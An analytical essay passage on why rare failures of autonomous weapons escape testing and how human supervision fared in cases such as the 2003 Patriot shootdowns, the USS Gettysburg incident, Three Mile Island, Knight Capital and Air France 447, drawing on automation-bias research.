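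The machine in the 200-attack example needs fewer trials because its fault is more common, but each trial is a whole operation. It would take about 150 operations in a row without the fault to show that the chance of it is below 2 percent, the level at which the machine stops being safer than people on average. Showing that the chance is below 0.5 percent would take about 600. Even if the true chance were 0.5 percent, the machine would have less than an even chance of completing 150 operations without the fault.

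These figures assume that no trial fails. Tests usually turn up some failures, and then more trials are needed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for a developer who expects the true failure rate to be about half the permitted maximum and wants to confirm it. For a maximum of 1 in 10,000, the formula requires roughly 77,000 randomly chosen cases. The paper says that collecting that much labelled test data usually takes a very long time, and recommends generating test cases by simulation.

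Simulation makes 30,000 trials affordable and can cover situations too dangerous to stage, but it includes only the conditions that somebody thought to put in. A simulated Pacific crossing would have caught the F-22 fault only if it had included the change of date. Real trials have a similar weakness if they repeat the same conditions. Thirty thousand runs over the same range in the same dry summer provide little more evidence about how a weapon performs in snow than a single run would.

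Another method estimates the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed. Suppose 10,000 trials turn up several kinds of failure, and five of them appear exactly once. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate puts the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind at about 5 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for deciding when to stop testing. Developers can check an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure after every trial and release the system once the limit is low enough.

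They prove that the chance of meeting something new shrinks towards zero as testing continues. They also point out that no number of trials fixed in advance can guarantee a low chance, because there might be a vast number of remaining kinds of failure, each very rare.

Their rule needs test cases that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a way the developers know. They demonstrated it on records of AI coding assistants, and a company that makes such assistants can replay requests from past users. A weapons developer has, at best, recordings of the last war, and the next one may involve different weather, different vehicles and an enemy who has studied the last one.

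### Millions of encounters over Iraq

Encounters added up quickly during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Batteries of the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In its review of the system's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It concluded that there were millions of possible occasions for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft.

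Multiplying 60 batteries by 41,000 flights gives the same order of magnitude, 2.46 million battery-flight pairs. The true number could be higher or lower, because no battery could see every flight but a battery could observe one aircraft many times. Taken at face value, two shootdowns in 2.46 million pairs is a rate of less than one in a million. To show beforehand that the rate was that low, the US Army would have needed about three million trials without a failure, more than the invasion provided.

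According to Scharre, Patriots engaged only 11 targets in the whole operation, so the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of their engagements. Both figures are correct. The first measures how rarely the system went wrong when a friendly aircraft was nearby, and the second measures how often it was wrong when it fired.

Test and combat results differ because real targets are rare in combat. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that catches every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a target will pick out as many friendly flights as enemy missiles. In a test with equal numbers of each, the same system would look almost perfect.

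The arithmetic assumes that failures happen by chance, which is only partly true of the Patriot. Its electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, and many training exercises had already exposed the weakness. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) find similar patterns before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They argue that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still produce a disaster.

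### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

If some faults always escape testing, it matters whether people can contain them when they appear. The best-known argument that people sometimes can't grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the American nuclear regulator's official account, the accident began at about 4 a.m. outside the nuclear part of the plant. Pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, and when pressure rose, a relief valve opened to release it. Both responses were correct. The valve then stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

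Cooling water was now escaping as steam, and the operators didn't know. They had no instrument for the water level around the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from a neighbouring tank, which seemed to have plenty. Fearing that this tank would overfill, they cut back the emergency water that was cooling the core. The core overheated and part of it melted. Scharre reports that the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve. The release of radiation was small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

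None of these faults was remarkable alone, and the operators' worst decision was reasonable given what their instruments showed. In *Normal accident at Three Mile Island*, the organisational theorist Charles Perrow (1981) argued that such accidents are "normal" for certain technologies, meaning they will happen sooner or later however careful people are. He developed the theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

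Perrow's theory rests on two properties, complexity and tight coupling, which AHRQ, an American health-research agency, defines in its summary of his book. A system is complex if no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled if a process, once under way, has to finish within a certain time. Complexity produces combinations of small failures that nobody expected, and tight coupling leaves nobody time to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

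Scharre applies this to weapons. A person who must approve each attack gives the system some slack, and removing that person tightens the coupling. A weapon that nobody can recall is about as tightly coupled as a machine can be, since nothing its operators learn after launch can delay it. The theory doesn't explain every disaster, however. At Minab, a single outdated record was enough to send missiles into a school, and the planners had years to correct it.

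### Organisations that seldom fail

Perrow's pessimism led a group of researchers to study organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where very young crews launch and land jets on a short, pitching deck among live bombs. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months. By Perrow's reasoning, these operations should have gone badly wrong, but they mostly didn't.

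The researchers credited constant training, in which nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another. They also noticed that rank mattered less than they had expected when aircraft were moving. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw something dangerous, and would not be punished for being wrong. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

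Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that wherever mistakes could be catastrophic, people and AI together must work like a high-reliability organisation, such as an aircraft carrier. Crews launching a weapon that nobody can recall can do some of this. They can question the target data before launch and investigate every odd result afterwards. But nobody can stop the weapon once it is in the air, as a sailor can stop flight operations on a carrier. Carrier crews also learn by launching aircraft day after day, whereas a military might fire a new autonomous weapon at a real enemy only a few times before relying on hundreds.

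Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think both Perrow and the high reliability researchers are wrong. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled technologies, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as much less complex, has always been dangerous. The high reliability researchers cited air traffic control as proof that tightly coupled systems can be safe, but it is loosely coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct errors.

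In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) even questioned whether Perrow's central example fits his theory. Later changes at American nuclear plants also count against the most pessimistic reading of the theory. After the accident, the regulator required better instruments, new operator training and regular emergency drills, and it says these changes made reactors significantly safer.

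The criticism by Leveson and colleagues is the most useful for weapons because it treats coupling as a design choice. Designers can leave time between detecting a target and striking it, or give the weapon a receiver for abort orders. The criticism does not show that testing could make such precautions unnecessary. If risk depends on the particular design and its surroundings, a good record for one weapon in one place is weak evidence about another weapon, or about the same weapon elsewhere.

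### Settings simple enough to test

A better reply to the problem of rare failures is to limit the situations and inputs a weapon has to handle. Scharre himself accepts that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully today against military vehicles, or undersea, where no civilians are present, as long as their operators restrict them tightly in time and space. He also thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled conditions. A weapon that responds only to certain radar signals has far fewer possible inputs than one that looks for trucks with a camera, and engineers can measure those signals and vary them on a test range.

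A narrow task also reduces the expected number of failures, because the weapons have fewer encounters. Suppose a navy will launch 1,000 radar-hunting weapons over a remote stretch of sea, and each will come across three radars that it should ignore. If 30,000 realistic trials produced no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At that limit, the navy should expect 0.3 wrong attacks across 3,000 encounters, with about a 26 percent chance of at least one. Across two million encounters, the same failure rate would produce about 200 failures.

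People outside the weapon can catch some of what the tests miss. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, stresses that every use of force passes through planning, rules of engagement and checks on where friendly forces are. But the same summary lists the inability of current test procedures to evaluate AI systems among the serious risks that militaries overlook. Wood and Rebera argue that experienced commanders with good judgement can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it. Such commanders might well refuse to send a weapon trained in open country into a city, but their experience won't help them anticipate a fault that nobody has seen.

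If a weapon is meant for a narrow set of conditions, the people who use it have to keep it within them. Those conditions can change when fishing boats enter remote waters or an enemy brings decoys. The paper on out-of-distribution detection notes that people sometimes deliberately use systems outside the conditions their designers specified.

In 2003, the Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged that it had destroyed eight of the nine it engaged and probably the ninth. The system ran largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the board found it a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

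## What accidents with automated systems show

People were supervising the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Two soldiers sat at radar screens in each battery's control vehicle, officers at a battalion command post oversaw several batteries, and operators could abort a missile in flight. A Harpy's crew may have none of this once the weapon is in the air. The shootdowns show how supervision can fail even when the equipment for it exists. Other crews in the same war held their fire, which allows a rough comparison.

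### Two ways to fire a Patriot

In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile system. He explains that in semi-automatic mode a battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In Scharre's terms, the Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in the second. The difference matters most when the operator is slow or confused, because a semi-automatic battery then does nothing and an automatic one launches.

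Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little would have been friendly in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step.

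In that war, Patriots also detected missiles that did not exist. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an official American review, counts 20 such detections. Batteries fired at some of them early on, but the review found no further cases after 23 January, presumably because engineers had fixed the equipment and software. Hawley also heard of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the risks of this kind of automation, but he says his arguments for caution had no effect.

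### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into what happened next:

1. A Patriot radar tracked the Tornado, and the battery's computer compared its flight path with a stored target profile for anti-radar missiles. The profile covered missiles from all over the world, so it was very broad, and a bomber coming down to land matched it.
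2. The battery sent a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which did not show up in the cockpit.
3. Coalition aircraft also replied to a simpler, unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery.
4. The radar screen showed a missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Both men aboard the Tornado died instantly.

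The soldiers could see very little for themselves, because the symbol on the screen showed only the computer's conclusion. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider information about the aircraft around them.

The inquiry found that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the soldiers had followed existing procedures.

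The Patriot case suggests that a supervisor may not prevent a weapon's first mistake. The crew had about a minute, while the American crew who spared the church in Serbia needed only nine seconds. But the crew over Serbia could see the target on camera, and the Patriot crew could check the computer's answer only against information from the same computer.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode, but they could not fire until somebody set a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

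Ten days after the first accident, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 fighter back to his aircraft carrier from a raid over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director, who controlled several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Patriot interceptors of this type switch on their own seeker as they approach the target. The seeker found White's aircraft instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed him.

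The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different, official account. According to Central Command's summary, operators at two batteries and the command post all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each site's report made operators at the others more confident, and the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details.

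A third account, by Robert Riggs, supports Hawley about the order. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the accident. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) cites unnamed sources who said that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers up and that this set off an automated launch of two missiles. The soldiers could have opened a screen of flight data to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

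Hawley's version is probably more accurate on this point. He studied the accident for the Army with access to the inquiry's documents, and Riggs's sources gave the same account more than a decade earlier. In both versions a person gave the order that led to the launch, but if Hawley is right, that person never decided to fire.

The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it created a new danger. With their launchers on standby, the batteries behaved like semi-autonomous weapons, because nothing would happen unless a person acted. One order turned them back into supervised autonomous weapons, and everyone had a few seconds to notice the change. A supervisor has to know what the weapon will do if nobody acts, and the tactical director apparently did not know this at the decisive moment.

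The agreement between the batteries also gave false reassurance. When two radars report the same missile, the second report is weak confirmation if both radars are the same model and suffer from the same interference. Another Patriot battery, in Jordan, had picked up false missile tracks before the invasion. According to an Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the units in Kuwait.

### A recall that nobody used

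Operators could still have aborted the missiles after launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, arguing that there was enough evidence at the time. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

Hawley's objection seems right. The soldiers had no reason to abort an attack on what looked like a missile about to hit them. According to Riggs's sources, the screens then showed the target destroyed, and the crews were euphoric until they learned what they had hit. Recall worked as designed but didn't help, because the people who could have ordered it believed the attack was right. It would have been no help at Minab for the same reason.

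*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier operational tests had shown that the Patriot batteries' software could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but that this information was never included in operators' training. Hawley also reports that the Army's inquiry considered the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

### The missiles that crews did not fire

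Human supervision of the Patriot sometimes failed, but Riggs also describes several occasions when people held back, so the record is not an argument for doing without supervision.

He saw one of them himself, in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers at the battalion's operations centre were watching what looked like an Iraqi missile when an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

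The others come from his unnamed sources. On the night White died, a battery about 100 miles to the south was tracking the second F/A-18 from White's flight. The jet's symbol suddenly changed from an unknown aircraft to an enemy missile, and the battery received orders to launch. Its officers waited, looked at the flight data and did not fire.

The next day the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles on its radar at once and lost contact with its command post. The officers were authorised to shoot in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and took no action. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

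The two batteries on the night of 2 April belonged to the same battalion and had the same kind of equipment, and each had a friendly jet on its screen marked as a missile. The battery nearer the front had only seconds before the predicted impact, while the one to the south had time to open the flight data. The supervisor with more time did better, as the recall arithmetic would predict.

The events of the following day support Scharre's claim that a person can stop a faulty weapon after one bad strike. After one terrible mistake, the crew chose not to repeat it as many as fifteen times. An unsupervised battery with its launchers ready would have had nothing to stop it. It might not have hit fifteen aircraft, since some tracks could have been false or could have faded before a launch, but even three or four would have been a second disaster.

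This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the shootdowns. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can reconstruct what the radars displayed, and the sources may have wanted to make the crews look good. Riggs's own observation in Kuwait is stronger evidence, but in that case the person who intervened was a contractor who happened to know better.

The first accident did not make crews more cautious, perhaps because they were given the wrong explanation for it. Riggs reports that the soldiers who killed White had first heard that the Tornado's dead crew were to blame. If the two airmen were at fault, a soldier in Iraq had no reason to doubt the radar. Supervisors can learn from one mistake and prevent the next only if somebody explains it to them correctly in time, and after ten days nobody had.

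People outside the batteries eventually stopped the firing. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it had approved each shot. The batteries launched no more missiles in that phase of the war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of use. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down.

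The Army concluded that people needed more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that one briefing told crews to operate the Patriot manually and to avoid having batteries work alone, as the one that hit the Tornado had. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more oversight of major actions, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had made some of these changes but that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

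### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with Aegis, the computerised combat system on many American warships, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which has Aegis, decided when to fire, but the ship still shot down an American jet.

The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. In the early hours, the ship fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected just before the missile reached their jet, and rescuers pulled them from the sea. The second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

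The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor backup aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. Press accounts of the full report describe how the jets came to look like enemies:

- The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were on their way back.
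- The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had failed for about three hours that evening, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the firing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

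The sailors therefore labelled the returning jets as unknown and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The equipment had not provided the information that would have cleared the jets, but a person gave the order to fire both times, and the equipment did not select the jets as targets and fire by itself.

Investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent a Navy cruiser from shooting down a fighter jet it had mistaken for a missile, and that the admiral in command should have overruled the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer keeping watch for the admiral gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

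In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that an operator on the Gettysburg recognised one of the jets from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it. The report got stuck in the computer system, and the operator apparently never spoke up. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but she was not forceful enough to be heard over the noise. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain, but they are consistent with the official finding that the people with the right information failed to pass it on.

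The cruiser fired its two missiles within about a minute, and the order to stop, which took the admiral's staff five minutes, came too late to prevent either launch. At that rate, the ship could have fired roughly ten missiles before the order came. It had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. It is unclear why the firing stopped well before the order.

The jet's crew probably escaped the second missile through speed and luck, not because someone on the ship recalled it. They told investigators that they accelerated, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and went into the sea. Air Force Times and TWZ both give this version and mention no command from the ship. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the ship sent a command.

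The Gettysburg case is about as strong as the Tornado case as evidence against relying on human supervision to prevent the first error. The investigators' verdict makes it worse in one respect, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other information, while the people around the Gettysburg had plenty. Eyer explains that ships under attack are expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". If the identification equipment fails under that rule, every friendly aircraft becomes a possible target, and someone has to speak up to save it.

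The accident is stronger evidence for human control when many ships share a fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with the identification software existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, according to TWZ. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting in the region, and if software alone had decided when to fire, the shared fault could have led several of them to shoot at friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg's mistake also required a series of errors by tired people, which seldom happens on many ships at once. Luck may have helped prevent more such mistakes, since the other ships may not have met the same conditions.

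### Two trading failures and the speed of machines

The military cases involve several causes that are hard to separate. Some civil accidents show the effect of a single cause, and those involving trading software show most clearly what happens when a machine acts much faster than its supervisors can.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software. Technicians had installed it on seven of its eight servers but missed one, which began running an obsolete function that kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, found that the firm made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

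Knight's staff were at work the whole time and could see that something was wrong, but they didn't know the cause. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too. This first attempt at a fix multiplied the fault, though the firm eventually limited the loss by shutting the system down. A supervisor who can only stop a machine, not repair it while it runs, is less likely to make this mistake.

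American regulators traced much of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, into a volatile market. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than before. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

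No person could have judged the situation and intervened within those 14 seconds. A simple rule paused trading for five seconds, which gave other traders, human and automated, time to come back into the market. The crash is therefore evidence for building a stop into fast systems, but it is not strong evidence for or against human supervision. For weapons, it supports something like a limit on how many shots a system may fire before it must wait for a person.

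However, an exchange can pause trading for five seconds with little harm, whereas a warship that pauses its defenses while missiles approach may sink.

### A sudden handover and an idle monitor

Designers sometimes propose that a machine should handle routine conditions and call on a person when it meets something strange. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 did roughly this on 1 June 2009, when ice crystals blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. It disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then one pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilots never understood that it had stalled. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the airliner hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

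These pilots had training, working controls and more than four minutes, far longer than a Patriot crew has. The French investigators found that the sudden failure surprised the pilots, who lost their grasp of the situation almost at once. The accident is evidence against relying on a late handover. A distant operator who had to take over a drone ten seconds before impact, after it had flown itself for two hours, would have an even harder task.

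People can still be a useful fallback. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on the same type of aircraft and landed safely. The autopilot could not have continued without those readings, so the aircraft needed a pilot at that moment, even an imperfect one.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed its classification, it lost track of where she had been heading. When it finally predicted a collision, it did not request human help, and its designers had set it to delay hard braking for a second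 to avoid needless stops.

A safety operator sat behind the wheel to catch this kind of mistake but was looking at a phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving.

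The case supports supervision in principle, since 5.6 seconds was probably enough time to step in, but it counts against the kind of supervision Uber used. The operator had nothing to do unless something went wrong, and the car kept going if the operator did nothing. The C-RAM gun, by contrast, cannot fire until its operator presses a button. Inattention may leave an incoming shell unopposed, which can also kill people, but it cannot make the gun shoot down an airliner. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, help explain why operators with nothing to do are bad at monitoring.

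### Why accidents are a biased sample

All these cases are on record because something went wrong. Suppose automated systems select 100 wrong targets and their crews reject 98. Investigators will write two reports, each about a crew that failed to step in, and probably nothing about the other 98. Anyone who reads only those reports will conclude that supervisors never catch errors.

The Patriot is one of the few cases with any information about the missing 98. Riggs reported that crews saw hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, compared with two shootdowns. The supervisors can't be credited with every track that did not lead to a launch, because many probably disappeared by themselves or appeared when the launchers were out of range or on standby. A person deliberately refused a wrong target somewhere between a handful and a few hundred times, and no closer estimate is possible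 without the recordings.

Accident records for unsupervised weapons may be even less complete. Nobody watched the quadcopters near Bakhmut, so if one had killed a civilian, perhaps nobody would have found out. When a supervised weapon fails, its operators can testify and there is usually an inquiry, so its failures are easier to count.

There are also very few unsupervised weapons to compare with. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". That has changed in Ukraine, but the militaries there do not publish accident figures. The ideal evidence would be a comparison of two identical weapons on the same task, one with a supervisor and one without. The two Patriot batteries on 2 April come closest to a matched pair, but both had supervisors.

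An accident is more fairly counted as a failure of supervision if the crew had the information, the time and the authority to act. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information. The Gettysburg's captain and the admiral above him had all three within reach, and the mistake still happened, so it counts as a failure of supervision. Hawley argues that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If so, the Tornado and the F/A-18 are examples of what weapons do without real supervision, and they become evidence in favour of supervision. The argument has some force, because the tactical director who misunderstood his own order was hardly in control. But if every failure of supervision counts as an absence of supervision, no accident could ever be evidence against it.

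Investigators' methods can also make supervision look more effective than it is. They start from a known disaster and work backwards to the people who could have stopped it, so each missed opportunity looks much more obvious than it did at the time. The Army's proposed reprimand for the tactical director is an example. Institutions may also prefer findings that blame individuals. Eyer writes that Navy staff used to call a ship's commander "the sacrificial captain" because blaming one person discouraged questions about equipment and training. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigators described the Gettysburg captain's decision as neither reasonable nor prudent, but they also listed faulty equipment and poor training.

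People make similar mistakes without automation. The Defense Science Board counted a third case of fratricide involving the Patriot in 2003, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy one. A fair comparison would measure the Patriot's errors against those of soldiers and pilots doing the same job manually, but this is impossible for ballistic missile defense because people can't intercept ballistic missiles manually.

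The civil cases have another limitation: nobody was trying to make Flight 447 stall or to trick Uber's car. The military cases share much of this limitation. In 2003 and 2024 the wrong identifications came from broken equipment, interference, badly chosen settings and misunderstandings on the crews' own side. The Iraqis and the Houthis contributed mainly by making the crews expect an attack. An enemy trying to cause such errors could target the software, and could also flood the supervisors with alarms until they stopped checking.

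## When the human supervisor is the weak part

Supervisors can stop checking even when no enemy is flooding them with alarms. If the person at the screen approves whatever the machine proposes, a weapon with a working abort button may be hardly safer than one without.

### Why watching a machine is hard

Someone who watches a machine do a job usually knows less about how the job is going than someone who does it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes decades of research on this. People who only monitor a system notice failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out what the system has been doing before they can step in. They also pay less attention as the system becomes more reliable.

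If a program that proposes targets is wrong once in 1,000 times and its supervisor reviews 50 proposals a day, the supervisor will see a wrong one about every 20 days. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 in 10,000, that becomes about every 200 days. Between errors, a supervisor who studies every picture and one who presses "approve" without looking get the same results, so their commander can't tell them apart.

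Skills fade as well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. One said that after seeing the system do a good job, "I become mindless." Another, who generated all their code with AI, said their coding skills were getting rusty. A drone operator who never picks out a target by eye could similarly lose the ability to tell when the software has picked the wrong one. Participants did check more carefully when they thought the stakes were high, but an operator who approves strikes every day may stop seeing any one of them as high-stakes.

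Automation bias takes two forms. A person may do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as in the Tempe crash, or may act on a wrong output, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this bias can get worse when machines produce more decisions than people can review. Reviewers begin by trusting the output too much, then approve by reflex, and eventually lose the knowledge they need to disagree. This can go on for a long time before an accident reveals it.

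### How often people follow a wrong machine

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the clearest experiment, which comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
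|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong suggestions misled most of these specialists, even though they were doing their normal kind of work. But the simulated AI system was wrong 30 percent of the time, and nobody would keep using a real one with that error rate. A more accurate system might mislead people even more. A research review by Lyell and Coiera found that people follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies.

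If weapon supervisors performed like these radiologists, they would still be worth having. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A supervisor as good as the very experienced group would stop about 9 of the 20, and one like the inexperienced group about 4. Supervisors also refuse some correct targets, and a 5 percent refusal rate would block 49 proper attacks. An army hunting trucks can usually accept that, but a ship under missile attack can't.

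In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, either an AI program or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

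People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Even with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have scored 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the experiment shows more about who listens to AI than about how often a trained operator would make an error by following it.

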